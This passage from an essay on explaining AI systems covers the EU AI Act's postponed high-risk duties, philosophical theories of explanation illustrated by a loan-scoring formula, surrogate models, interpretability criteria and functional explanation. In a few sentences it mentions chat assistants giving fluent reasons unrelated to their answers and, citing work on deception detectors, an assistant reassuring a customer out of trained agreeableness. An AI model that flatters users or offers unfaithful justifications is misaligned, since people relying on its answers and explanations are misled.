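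None of the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems. Until December 2027, a deployer who wants to know a hiring system's accuracy has to ask the provider, and the Act doesn't oblige the provider to answer.

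### A tool with no single use plan

The idea of an intended purpose is typical of product safety law, but MLex's *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* observes that it fits general-purpose AI poorly. Unlike a company that sells lifts, a company that sells access to a large language model doesn't know what people will do with it.

Lawyers and officials have given different accounts of who defines the intended purpose of such a system. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) writes that the user defines it, in the regulatory sense, because the user determines the system's specific use. The Act's definition, however, refers only to the provider's intention, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) start from how the provider presents the system. If the provider presents it as useful for almost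 anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them. For example, if a provider's terms forbid using its assistant to rank job applicants but its sales page shows a recruiter doing exactly that, the Commission would go by the overall presentation.

A user may still take on the provider's duties, as when an employer turns a system into a tool for ranking applicants although the provider has clearly limited it to other uses. This is close to Houkes's view that anyone who devises a new use plan and passes it on is acting as a designer. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

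Whoever is legally responsible, the user of a general-purpose model still has to work out how to use it. Vermaas and Houkes point out that it isn't enough to tell the crew of a nuclear power station that it is for producing electricity. The crew needs a plan of action, and so needs training. Vermaas and Houkes also suspected that their analysis suited software design less well than other kinds, because software designers may concentrate on what the program does and think much less about how people will use it. A chat assistant is an extreme case, because the only plan that comes with it is to type something and read the reply. The user has to work out the rest, including how to check the answer.

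Morton's method of comparing objects doesn't help much here either. It works by elimination, which depends on each artefact filling a gap that others leave. A language model overlaps with dictionaries, calculators, search engines and colleagues, so users can't rule out any of its possible functions by comparing it with them.

Some developers publish long statements of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Users can learn from these documents, among other things, whose instructions take priority. In the Model Spec, OpenAI's own basic rules come first, then the instructions of the business that built the product, then the user's. So if a bank's chatbot refuses to suggest a recipe, the customer can guess that the bank has restricted it. Anthropic wants Claude to tell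 users what it can't help with in a given product, even if it can't tell them why, so they can look elsewhere.

The documents also give users grounds for complaint. If a company has stated that its model should not flatter people, a user who receives flattery can call it a failure, when she might otherwise have thought it was a feature. De Ridder derives this kind of "ought" from what a designer says.

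But these are statements of intention, and both companies acknowledge that their models fall short of them. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec and that the public version may leave out details. Anthropic expects that parts of Claude's character will not fit the constitution, because its training methods are imperfect, and it has specialised models that the constitution doesn't cover. Neither document shows how often the model answers questions about leases correctly, which is what someone with a question about her lease most needs to know. To find that out, she needs test results on questions like hers.

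### How well users understand the systems they use

If Houkes is right that users know artefacts mainly through know-how, most of their questions should be about how to do things. Droste, Deters and colleagues provide some evidence in *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024). In early 2023 they asked 84 people about the three programs each had used most recently, mostly messengers, office software, websites and the like. To avoid leading questions, they asked what had confused or frustrated people and what else people wanted to know, not whether they wanted explanations. They found 315 needs for explanation in the answers and sorted them into five groups.

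| What needed explaining | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How to operate or navigate the program | 50.5% | How to sort e-mails into folders automatically |
| Why the program behaved as it did | 30.2% | Why the events in a shared calendar were inaccessible |
| Terms and features specific to the program or its field | 8.6% | What "experimental sharpening" means |
| Privacy and security | 7.3% | Which personal data the program stores |
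| The layout of the screen | 3.5% | Why buttons moved after an update |

Only 15 of the 315, or 4.8 per cent, concerned an algorithm or its outputs, the main focus of explainable AI. No group covered the question "what is this program for?", presumably because people had already chosen the programs they were describing. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through LinkedIn and their own institution's notice board. The survey also provides little evidence about systems that some people use on others, such as credit scoring, where the person affected doesn't operate the system and may care much more about the algorithm.

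People can ask few questions about how something works without knowing the answers. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported a series of experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand how something works until they try to explain it. In the first experiment, 16 graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood each of 48 items. They then wrote the fullest explanation they could of how a few of the items worked, such as a zip or a cylinder lock, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, as did those of other students in later experiments.

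Rozenblit and Keil found no such drop for procedures, such as how to bake biscuits, or for the plots of films. People could judge fairly well whether they knew how to do something, but were poor judges of whether they knew how something worked. This fits Houkes's distinction well, and suggests that someone who uses a program fluently every day may mistake her know-how for an understanding of how the program works.

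Explanations don't necessarily fix this. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues tested 147 people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants saw explanations that divided each of an AI model's predictions into contributions from individual inputs, and had to work out from these how the model behaved in general. They became less confident in their understanding after the researchers examined it. They had mistaken seeing why the model gave particular outputs for understanding the whole model.

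Chatbots add another source of false confidence because they explain their answers in fluent prose. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to test questions, along with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations increased their confidence in the answers, even when the answers were no more likely to be correct. Participants judged accuracy better when the wording of the explanations reflected the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities.

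In a larger experiment, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could get good results from a chatbot. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the control group. Much of the drop in accuracy occurred in the conversation, where people left out symptoms or didn't take up a correct suggestion. They all knew that they could ask a chatbot about an illness, but many didn't know what to tell it. The models, which included GPT-4o, are old by now, and newer ones may ask better questions.

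## What an explanation of a system's behaviour must provide

As De Ridder argued against Kroes, studying a thing's parts can show how it performs its function but not what that function is. But he finds two links between explaining how a thing works and establishing what it is for. First, an engineer who can explain how a machine pumps water has very good evidence for calling it a pump. Second, when a machine breaks, an explanation of how it works becomes an explanation of how it should have worked, for example that this spring should push that lever. Repairers need this explanation because they find faults by comparing what the parts do with what they should do. De Ridder argues that this reasoning isn't circular, even though the engineer uses an explanation to support a claim about function and a claim about function to say what the parts should do. Her beliefs about the parts, he says,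 rest on observation, experiment and testimony, which don't depend on the function.

Suppose a lender's model approves a loan if the applicant's income minus twice her debt is at least 20, with all amounts in thousands of pounds. One applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 15. Her score is 40 − 30 = 10, so the model refuses her. De Ridder describes two strategies for explaining behaviour like this:

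- *Top-down*: divide the behaviour into simpler behaviours, and say which part takes care of each. The model doubles the debt, subtracts the result from the income and compares the difference with 20. A line or two of code performs each step.
- *Bottom-up*: identify the parts, describe their physical features and arrangement, and show how their behaviours add up to the behaviour of the whole. The computer stores the debt of 15 as the binary number 1111. A circuit shifts the digits one place to the left and puts a zero at the end, which gives 11110, or 30. Other circuits do the subtraction and the comparison.

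Both explanations are mechanistic, but the top-down one treats the circuits as a black box. De Ridder thinks it can still be a good explanation, not merely one that satisfies the person asking. He doesn't argue for this, but the loan model supports his view, since the same three steps would explain the refusal if a clerk did the sums on paper.

Researchers often cannot complete either strategy for a trained neural network, because they know its weights but usually not the procedure it follows.

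### Four theories of explanation

Modern debate about what counts as an explanation begins with the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" roughly means lawful), which Carl Hempel published with Paul Oppenheim in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel required a sound argument with the event as its conclusion and a law of nature as an indispensable premise. The law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure can help explain why a particular gas expanded. Even if every member of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 is bald, that doesn't explain why any of them is. For Hempel, an explanation helps people understand an event by showing that it was to be expected.

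The refusal fits this pattern because the model refuses everyone who scores below 20, and the applicant scores 10. The lender could change the general premise tomorrow, so it isn't a law of nature. But it isn't an accident like the bald school board either, since it also covers people who never apply: those who score below 20 would be refused if they did. Biology and economics contain many generalisations with limited scope, and philosophers disagree about whether to call them laws.

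The standard counterexample is a flagpole. One can deduce the length of its shadow from its height and the angle of the sun, and this explains the shadow. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow and the angle, but this doesn't explain why the pole is that high. The loan model allows a similar deduction. The applicant has a debt of 15 and the model refused her, so the lender's rule implies that her income is below 50, but this doesn't explain why she earns so little. Wesley Salmon's counterexample is a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. No man who takes them gets pregnant, so one would expect this outcome, but the pills made no difference to it.

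James Woodward's theory deals with both cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), Woodward requires an explanation to cite a causal generalisation and the actual circumstances, and to show how the outcome would have differed if someone had changed those circumstances. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but altering the shadow with a lamp wouldn't change the pole. If the man stopped taking the pills, he still wouldn't get pregnant. The generalisation may have limits. Hooke's law, for example, describes how hard a spring pulls back only until the spring is stretched so far that it breaks. For the applicant, Woodward's theory supports a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the result. The model would have approved her if her debt had been 10 or her income had been 50.

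Counterfactual theories of explanation have trouble with pre-emption. Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's rock reaches the same spot. Billy's throw explains why the bottle broke, but the bottle would have broken without it. Similarly, suppose a lender's software rejects anyone who has missed a payment before the model runs, and an applicant has missed one. The missed payment caused the refusal, but without it the model would have refused her. Woodward responds by holding fixed other facts about what happened. Given that Suzy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would have survived if Billy hadn't thrown his. This identifies the right cause, but an applicant who still wants a loan needs to know about both obstacles.

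Carl Craver, one of the "new mechanists", holds that an explanation must do more than answer what-if questions. A randomised trial can show that a drug brings about recovery without showing how the drug works. Showing how it works requires describing the parts involved, what they do and how they are organised. Craver applies this standard strictly. He calls Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the electrical signal in nerve cells a "mechanism sketch" because it refers to channels in the cell's membrane but doesn't specify the molecular mechanisms that open and close them.

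Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Magnets and fluids behave in similar ways near their critical points (for a magnet, the temperature at which it loses its magnetism), and physicists explain the similarity by showing that most of the physical details make no difference. Similarly, if the lender's website, its phone app and a clerk working by hand all refuse the applicant, the formula they share explains why they agree. Defenders of mechanisms answer that they want only *relevant* detail, but then they need a test of relevance. Michael Strevens proposes starting with all the causal influences on an event and removing whatever isn't needed to derive that the event happened. In the applicant's case, this leaves only the fact that her score was below 20.

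Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that whether the answer is good depends on the context in which someone asks. The context supplies a contrast (why this rather than that?) and a standard of relevance. If the applicant asks why the model refused her but approved her sister, who also earns 40 but owes only 8, the answer is her debt. If she asks why it approved a colleague who also owes 15 but earns 55, the answer is her income. Van Fraassen also tells a story in which a shadow does explain the height of a tower, by giving its purpose, because the owner built the tower to cast a shadow on a particular spot.

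Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that without limits on relevance, anything can explain anything. If someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on the day he did, and considers the positions of the stars relevant, an astrologer's answer would count as an explanation. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, suggest that a theory is thoroughly pragmatic only if explanations keep a contextual element even after someone has made the context explicit. Explanations in the loan example don't seem to keep one. The applicant's interests determine which question she asks, but once she has said "rather than my sister", whether her debt is the right answer depends only on the model and the two women's figures.

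### Finding the nearest approval

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) argues that people affected by automated decisions need answers to contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. The paper relies on a review by Tim Miller, who found that people ask questions of this kind, expect to hear one or two causes out of many, and often reach an explanation through conversation.

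They describe a way to compute such answers. Let **x** be the applicant's data, *f* the model's score, *T* the score she needs, and *d*(**c**, **x**) the distance between her data and some alternative data **c**. The method looks for the **c** that solves

min over **c**, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(**c**) − *T*)² + *d*(**c**, **x**)

*λ* is a penalty for missing the target, *T*. Because *λ* can grow without limit, the solution has to reach *T*, and the method chooses the nearest alternative that does. Here **x** is an income of 40 and a debt of 15, and *T* is 20. The choice of nearest alternative depends on how one measures distance.

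| Measure of distance | Nearest approved case |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes in income and debt | Income 40, debt 10 |
| Straight line on a graph of income and debt | Income 42, debt 11 |
| Sum of the changes, with debt counted three times | Income 50, debt 15 |

All three answers are exactly true of the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues count this as an advantage, because nobody has to approximate the model or work out where the approximation holds. But somebody has to choose the measure of distance, and if they choose poorly, the applicant could be told to earn £10,000 more when she could more easily pay off £5,000 of debt. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that the alternative may also be irrelevant to what she wants to know. If she suspects that the lender treats women unfairly, it doesn't help her to hear that a debt of 10 would have been low enough.

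The applicant can learn much more from two alternatives than from one. If she knows that a straight line separates approvals from refusals, she can draw it through the points for income 40, debt 10 and income 50, debt 15, and work out the entire rule. If the model has a complicated boundary, she can learn little about the rest of it from a few such points.

### A surrogate rule and where it fails

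Much work in explainable AI instead uses a surrogate model, a simpler model built to imitate a complex one so that people can follow it. Suppose the lender offers the surrogate rule "refuse if debt exceeds 12". This rule gives the right result for the applicant but the wrong one for someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 15. The model gives that person a score of 60 − 30 = 30 and approves them.

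At an income of 44, the surrogate always matches the model, because the largest debt the model accepts is (44 − 20)/2 = 12. It makes more mistakes the further an income is from 44. If debts are spread evenly from 0 to 24 and incomes from 40 to 48, the surrogate matches the model in about 96 per cent of cases. With the same debts but incomes spread from 20 to 68, it matches in 75 per cent.

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works for most everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Such a model is useful to people who know where it fails but can mislead others. For example, the applicant might hear that the limit is 12, pay off £3,000 of her debt and reapply. Her score would then be 40 − 24 = 16, and the model would refuse her again.

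Many surrogates consist of weights that indicate how much each input contributed to the result. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that one first has to ask, "compared to what?" A researcher can delete a word from a document to see what difference it makes, but can't delete the salary or debt from a loan application and has to substitute another value. Compared with having no debt, an applicant's debt of 15 lowers her score by 30 points. Compared with a debt of 12, it lowers her score by 6, and compared with a debt of 20, it raises her score by 10. So her debt can count against her or in her favour, depending on which value was chosen for the comparison, and she may never be told which it was.

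The loan score is simple in one way, because each extra £1,000 of debt always lowers it by two points. Fixed weights like this can't describe the reasoning in Miller's example of identifying an animal. Someone who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee won't change his mind if it turns out to have three wings, since it may have lost one. If it has two, he may decide that it is a fly. To accept that it is a spider, he needs to hear both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings.

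Mittelstadt and colleagues also warn that whoever chooses the explanation can use it to discourage complaints. For example, a lender could blame a refusal on the applicant's postcode, which sounds acceptable but can stand in for a legally protected characteristic such as race.

### Whether a simplified explanation is good enough

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) argues that a simplified explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified if it is brief and lets people predict the system's outputs much better than chance.

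Zerilli mainly compares machines with human officials. If a council bans tall buildings, it can give the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members. People accept these reasons even though they leave out nearly everything that happened in the members' brains. Zerilli thinks that a machine doing an official's job should normally meet the same standard, so its explanations should predict its decisions at least as well as officials' explanations predict theirs. He admits that this standard is hard to apply, because it may be impossible to measure how well people's stated reasons match their real motives. He also assumes that the machine has no hidden motives. That assumption is safe for a loan model but less so for a chat assistant, which can give a fluent reason that played no part in its answer.

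Zerilli doesn't think prediction alone is enough to explain a system, because someone could predict it perfectly by running a copy of it and still not know why it acts as it does. A brief explanation gives people a reason they can assess. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues used a surrogate model to show that a network that distinguished wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. Snow isn't a feature of wolves, so this explanation is enough to show that the classifications were unjustified.

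He also sees value in some explanations that name the wrong cause. A model might predict reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation that cites race would be misleading, because the model doesn't receive race as an input. But if the explanation accurately predicts the model's scores, it also reveals a pattern that people should know about.

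The loan surrogate is a difficult case for Zerilli. It is brief and about 96 per cent accurate for incomes between 40 and 48, so it seems to meet both of his conditions. But someone who used it to judge the lender would wrongly conclude that the lender ignores income. Its high overall accuracy doesn't help the applicant much either, because its mistakes are at the boundary between refusals and approvals, which she needs to know exactly. Zerilli could reply that "your debt is too high for your income" is a better short explanation. That explanation is true, although it doesn't tell her how much debt to pay off.

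Cynthia Rudin, one of the critics Zerilli answers, thinks people should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. The lender could easily do this by publishing the formula.

Zerilli accepts that engineers need deeper explanations to repair and improve systems. Other people may also need them when they know a system's reason but can't tell whether that reason is good. For example, a system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover, probably because doctors treat them more aggressively. A hospital that didn't know the cause might wrongly give these patients less care.

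The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, since Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept surrogates as explanations for people who understand their limits. They are right to worry about giving surrogates to everyone else, at least when people will act on the explanation. If the lender had added "for incomes of about 44" to its surrogate rule, the applicant would have had reason to ask about her own limit before paying off £3,000.

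### Criteria for explaining a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard for mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to find out what the internal parts of a trained neural network do. They say that an explanation in this field must be:

- *Model-level*: it is about the network itself and not the software around it.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
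- *Causal-mechanistic*: it gives a chain of causes, step by step, without gaps.
- *Falsifiable*: it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

Everyday examples illustrate two of the criteria. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, the explanation gives a chain of causes but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. If someone says that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms, the explanation refers to real things but gives no steps. The third criterion also rules out explanations that only cite a correlation, a general law or a purpose.

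The surrogate rule for loans is falsifiable, and the person with an income of 60 and a debt of 15 shows that it does not always hold. The rule isn't ontic, because the model contains no debt limit of 12.

An explanation can predict every output correctly and still describe the wrong process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's. Suppose an explanation says that the loan model subtracts 20 from the income, halves the result to find the largest acceptable debt, and compares the applicant's debt with that limit. For an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, the limit is (40 − 20)/2 = 10, so the debt is too high. This explanation gives the right result for every possible applicant, but the model never calculates a debt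 limit. An engineer who wanted to change the halving step wouldn't find one. Comparing outputs couldn't expose the mistake, so the engineer would have to examine the model's parts or experiment on them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the model-level criterion has a drawback, since people usually deal with whole systems. If the lender's software rejected the applicant for a missed payment before the model ran, even a perfect explanation of the model wouldn't explain why she was refused.

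Competing explanations can also seem to meet all four criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two research teams who gave apparently valid explanations of the same model, although the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent. To help researchers choose in such cases, they list features that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, success in predicting new data, and being hard to vary. The last idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is easy to vary if people can keep adjusting it to fit whatever they observe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an explanation *E* the score

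*hv*(*E*) = log *Acc*(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *Acc*(*E*) is the probability of the observed data if *E* is true, and *k*(*E*) is a measure of *E*'s complexity. They call *E* hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score.

The same formula can compare the surrogate with the exact rule. The surrogate's condition for refusal is "debt>12" and the exact rule's is "income-2*debt<20". At 8 bits per character, their lengths *k* are 56 and 128 bits. The comparison assumes that the surrogate predicts each decision with a confidence equal to its success rate (96 or 75 per cent) and that the exact rule predicts every decision with certainty. The scores below use logarithms to base 2, and higher is better.

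| Decisions to explain | Surrogate | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100, with incomes from 40 to 48 | −80 | −128 |
| 1,000, with incomes from 40 to 48 | −298 | −128 |
| 100, with incomes from 20 to 68 | −137 | −128 |

The surrogate scores higher only for the small group of applicants with similar incomes. With more decisions or more varied incomes, its mistakes lower its score more than its brevity raises it. A different measure of complexity would change these scores, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently.

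### Four requirements and their conflicts

Software engineers have started to turn ideas like these into specifications. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (*In Terms of Explainability*, 2026) define an explanation relative to an audience, a context and a goal. They require its content and presentation to suit the audience, and they consider timing, since a passenger benefits from hearing about roadworks before her car reaches them. In their final definition, only "provably correct" information that measurably improves understanding counts as an explanation. This definition might work for a coffee machine with a well-documented design, but it is too strict for large neural networks, because researchers rarely have a model of such a network's workings from which they could prove an explanation correct.

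A less strict list has four requirements:

- *Truth about the system*: what the explanation says about the system is correct, and it indicates where any simplification stops working.
- *Relevance to the question*: it addresses the contrast the person has in mind.
- *Intelligibility to the audience*: the people who receive it can understand it.
- *Support for prediction or action*: it helps them to work out what the system will do in other cases, or what they could do to get a different result.

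The third requirement is that an explanation enable its audience to reach a justified understanding. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) says that explaining something means giving an audience information that enables them to do this, and that merely feeling they understand isn't enough. The information they need also depends on their goals. To build their own Lego model of Hogwarts, for example, they need an explanation that tells them how.

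Truth and intelligibility conflict when a system is too large for anyone to follow every step, because any summary has to leave something out. How much it can leave out depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to monitor or steer a model.

An explanation can also be a good guide to action even if it describes the system's workings incorrectly. The applicant would probably learn most from the account that calculates the largest acceptable debt, because it gives her limit, 10, and shows how that limit would rise with her income. The model doesn't work that way, but the lender can avoid misleading her by presenting the calculation as a way to predict the model's decisions, without claiming that the model performs it.

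Information that is relevant to one audience may not be relevant to another. Lazar argues that people who use computer systems to govern others owe explanations to the whole political community, whose members must be able to tell whether this power is legitimate. If a government used a similar formula to allocate welfare payments, a refused applicant might want to know what she could change, while other citizens might want to know whether the formula was fair. Telling the applicant that a debt of 10 would have been low enough would answer her question, but it wouldn't show other citizens whether the formula was fair.

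The lender could show the applicant the nearest approved case, show a regulator the formula, and show an engineer the steps in the code. It could also check that these explanations agree, because it knows the formula and can read the code. The developers of a large neural network have no such formula, so they need separate evidence for each explanation they give.

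## Explaining a system by its purpose

Many cash machines return the customer's card before they release the money. An engineer could explain this by describing the program, which waits until a sensor shows that the card has gone. Most people would find it more useful to know the purpose, which is to stop customers from leaving their cards behind. People tend to walk away once they have their money.

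Explanations of the form "it has X in order to Y" give a feature's purpose but not how it works. Aristotle applied them very widely. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, cite his view that rocks fall in order to reach their natural place. Few adults would now accept that explanation of rocks, but people still routinely explain tools and software this way. Such explanations are especially tempting for systems whose workings nobody can follow, because one can name a purpose without knowing anything about the parts.

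### Putting the effect before the cause

At first glance, these explanations get the order of events wrong. The programmer fixed the sequence in which the card and cash come out long before today's customer took her card, so her taking it can't have caused that sequence. If she forgets the card anyway, the explanation seems to cite an event that never happened.

Hempel and Oppenheim answered that a goal can be shorthand for an intention. The designer first wanted customers to keep their cards, then chose the sequence. That intention existed whether or not any particular customer remembers her card.

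Wright's account, on which a thing is there because of what it does, gives a second answer that needs no such intention. Suppose an online shop shows half its visitors a green button and half a grey one, and keeps the green one because more people buy. If the green button works because it stands out on the page, then "The button is green in order to stand out" is true, even if nobody at the shop knows why it works. It is true because of what happened before today's visitor saw the button: it stood out in the trial, this raised sales, and the shop kept it.

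The first answer covers most features of hand-written software, and the second covers features that a company kept because they worked. Neither covers accidents, such as the factorial program returning 1,932,053,504 for 13, because nobody wanted that result or kept the program because of it. The designers' intention explains why a trained neural network exists, but they had no intention about any single weight. Only a history of selection could give the weights a purpose, and philosophers who disagree about whether crash tests select airbag triggers will disagree about training too. Cummins's causal-role functions don't help with the objection, because they describe what a part contributes now, not why it is there.

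Lombrozo and Carey tested which of these histories lead people to accept a purpose explanation. They gave 36 Harvard undergraduates three short stories each. In some stories, Sally owns a park where tourists picnic in caves, and she enlarges them. In one version she wants louder echoes. In another she has noticed that tourists prefer large caves, but not that they like the echoes. In a third she does it by accident while reinforcing the caves. Asked why the caves are large, students could accept or reject "because larger caves produce audible echoes". Across all the stories, 86 per cent accepted the purpose explanation when somebody had intended the effect, 50 per cent when the effect had mattered without anyone intending it, and 17 per cent when the change was an accident.

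The middle figure suggests that many people doubt Wright's answer, but in a later experiment 81 per cent of students who read three similar stories of the unintended kind in a row accepted the purpose explanation, against 58 per cent of those who read only one. Lombrozo and Carey conclude that people accept a purpose explanation only when the effect helped cause the feature, by a process regular enough to support predictions about new cases.

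A new use can give a thing a new purpose without explaining its features. Joo, Yousif and Knobe, in *Teleology beyond explanation*, asked 800 adults about objects such as metal tubes made as drinking straws, which a whole town later agreed to use only as wind chimes. On a scale from 0 to 7, people agreed more that the objects were *for* the new use (4.36) than for the old one (3.88). But when people were asked why the objects looked and felt as they did, the original purpose scored 4.92 and the new one 3.09. Similarly, students may now use a chat assistant mainly for homework, but that wouldn't explain a feature its developers added years earlier for programmers.

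### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was concerned more with what a thing will do next than with why it is there. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer.

| Stance | Assumption | What one can predict | When it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The object obeys the laws of nature, starting from its actual physical state | In principle everything, including breakdowns | When there are too many variables to calculate |
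| Design | Every part does its job | The move that the program prescribes | When the computer doesn't work as its designers intended |
| Intentional | The computer makes the most rational move, given its goals and information | The best move | When the design has weaknesses, when one misjudges the goals or information, or when no single move is best |

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to work out the strongest move and expect the computer to make it. Dennett didn't claim that the computer really had beliefs and desires, and wrote that one could call them "Intentional whatnots" without changing the predictions. The choice of stance depends on the job, so an opponent takes the intentional stance, someone improving the machine takes the design stance, and someone repairing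 it takes the physical stance.

The factorial program shows how the design stance fails. Someone who assumes that the 32-bit version works as intended will wrongly predict 6,227,020,800 for an input of 13. Dennett writes that one can predict malfunctions only from the physical stance, but the chip here is working properly. One can predict the wrong answer by following the program's instructions and taking into account the 32-bit limit on its numbers, which Dennett would count as the design stance at a finer level of detail. His claim fits hardware faults such as blown fuses better than mistakes in code. With a trained network, people can rarely move to a finer level like this, because no designer assigned functions to the individual weights.

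In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) distinguish two strategies that are both called the "design stance". In one, people assume only that a thing has a purpose and that its parts have functions. In the other, they also reconstruct what a rational designer had in mind. Dennett denies that designers' intentions settle what a thing is for, since an old iron can serve as a doorstop and a mainframe computer as an anchor. But when he discusses the chess computer, he seems to rely on knowing how its makers designed it.

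An engineer who finds a secret bonus in a ranking formula may predict the rankings perfectly by assuming that the bonus is there to favour certain companies, but her success doesn't show that anybody wanted those companies to benefit.

The intentional stance works well for a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, because we know what mice want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an observer who knows an animal's drives can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, researchers don't know which drives to attribute, if any. If a chat assistant assures a customer that her faulty phone is fine, the reply could result from wrong information or from training that made the assistant agreeable at the expense of accuracy. If the model only converses, researchers also have hardly any other behaviour to compare with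 its words.

Researchers still disagree about whether such systems are agents. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that there are good reasons to view some of them as intentional agents, while *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the agency people attribute to them. Dennett's approach does not require settling this dispute, but it does require identifying a system's goals correctly.

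### Kroll's case against inscrutability

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll thinks that people who call a system inscrutable are looking too hard at its machinery. The argument of Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, comes down to four premises:

1. People build or operate every system for some purpose.
2. Whoever puts a system to use has judged it adequate for that purpose, and has reasons for the judgement.
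3. Others can examine those reasons, and compare the system's results with its purpose, without tracing every step.
4. If the specification properly expresses the purpose, a system that meets the specification is fit for it.

Kroll concludes that no system is wholly inscrutable. Where people can't understand one, he blames whoever controls it for building it carelessly or keeping others from the information they need. He gives the example of online advertising, where it is hard to say why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but companies pay for the systems because they can measure the clicks and profits.

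An investigator can examine a system's fitness by studying the design process, including who chose the requirements and why they rejected the alternatives, or by measuring the system's inputs, outputs and effects on people. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lends Kroll some support by observing that people have always explained their decisions without knowing anything about the networks of cells in their brains. Everyday explanations, at least, therefore don't require knowledge of internal structure, though it might still be useful.

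Kroll's example of a bad credit model shows how useful it is to explain a system by its purpose. Suppose a lender trains a network on recorded interviews, and the specification requires that at least 95 per cent of the people it approves repay their loans. On past interviews, the repayment rate is 96 per cent. But the network has learnt to associate smart clothes with high incomes. Applicants find this out and borrow suits, and the rate falls to 88 per cent.

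The first two premises hold, since the lender had a clear purpose and a reasonable basis for thinking the network adequate. The fourth holds only because it is conditional. The specification didn't account for applicants changing how they dress, and nobody could discover that omission by checking the network against the specification.

The third premise is the hardest to defend here. Kroll would reject this model before anyone used it, because wearing good clothes doesn't make a person creditworthy. But the lender must first discover that the network relies on clothes. It could do so without tracing the network's steps, by recording the same applicant in two outfits, but only if someone thought to try that. The network might instead have relied on accents, lighting or the furniture in the background. If the lender knew something about the network's workings, it would know which experiments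 to run. Kroll also recommends regularly measuring systems in use, which would reveal the falling repayments, but only after the lender had made some bad loans.

COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in decisions such as bail, gives the third premise better support. Its design required a given score to correspond to the same risk of re-arrest for everyone. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who were not re-arrested, black people had been rated high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll explains that this disparity follows mathematically from the design requirement and the groups' different arrest rates. An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows how. In both groups, 60 per cent of those rated high-risk and 20 per cent of those rated low-risk are re-arrested.

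| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | 500 people, 300 re-arrests | 300 people, 180 re-arrests |
| Low rating | 500 people, 100 re-arrests | 700 people, 140 re-arrests |
| No re-arrest | 600 people | 680 people |
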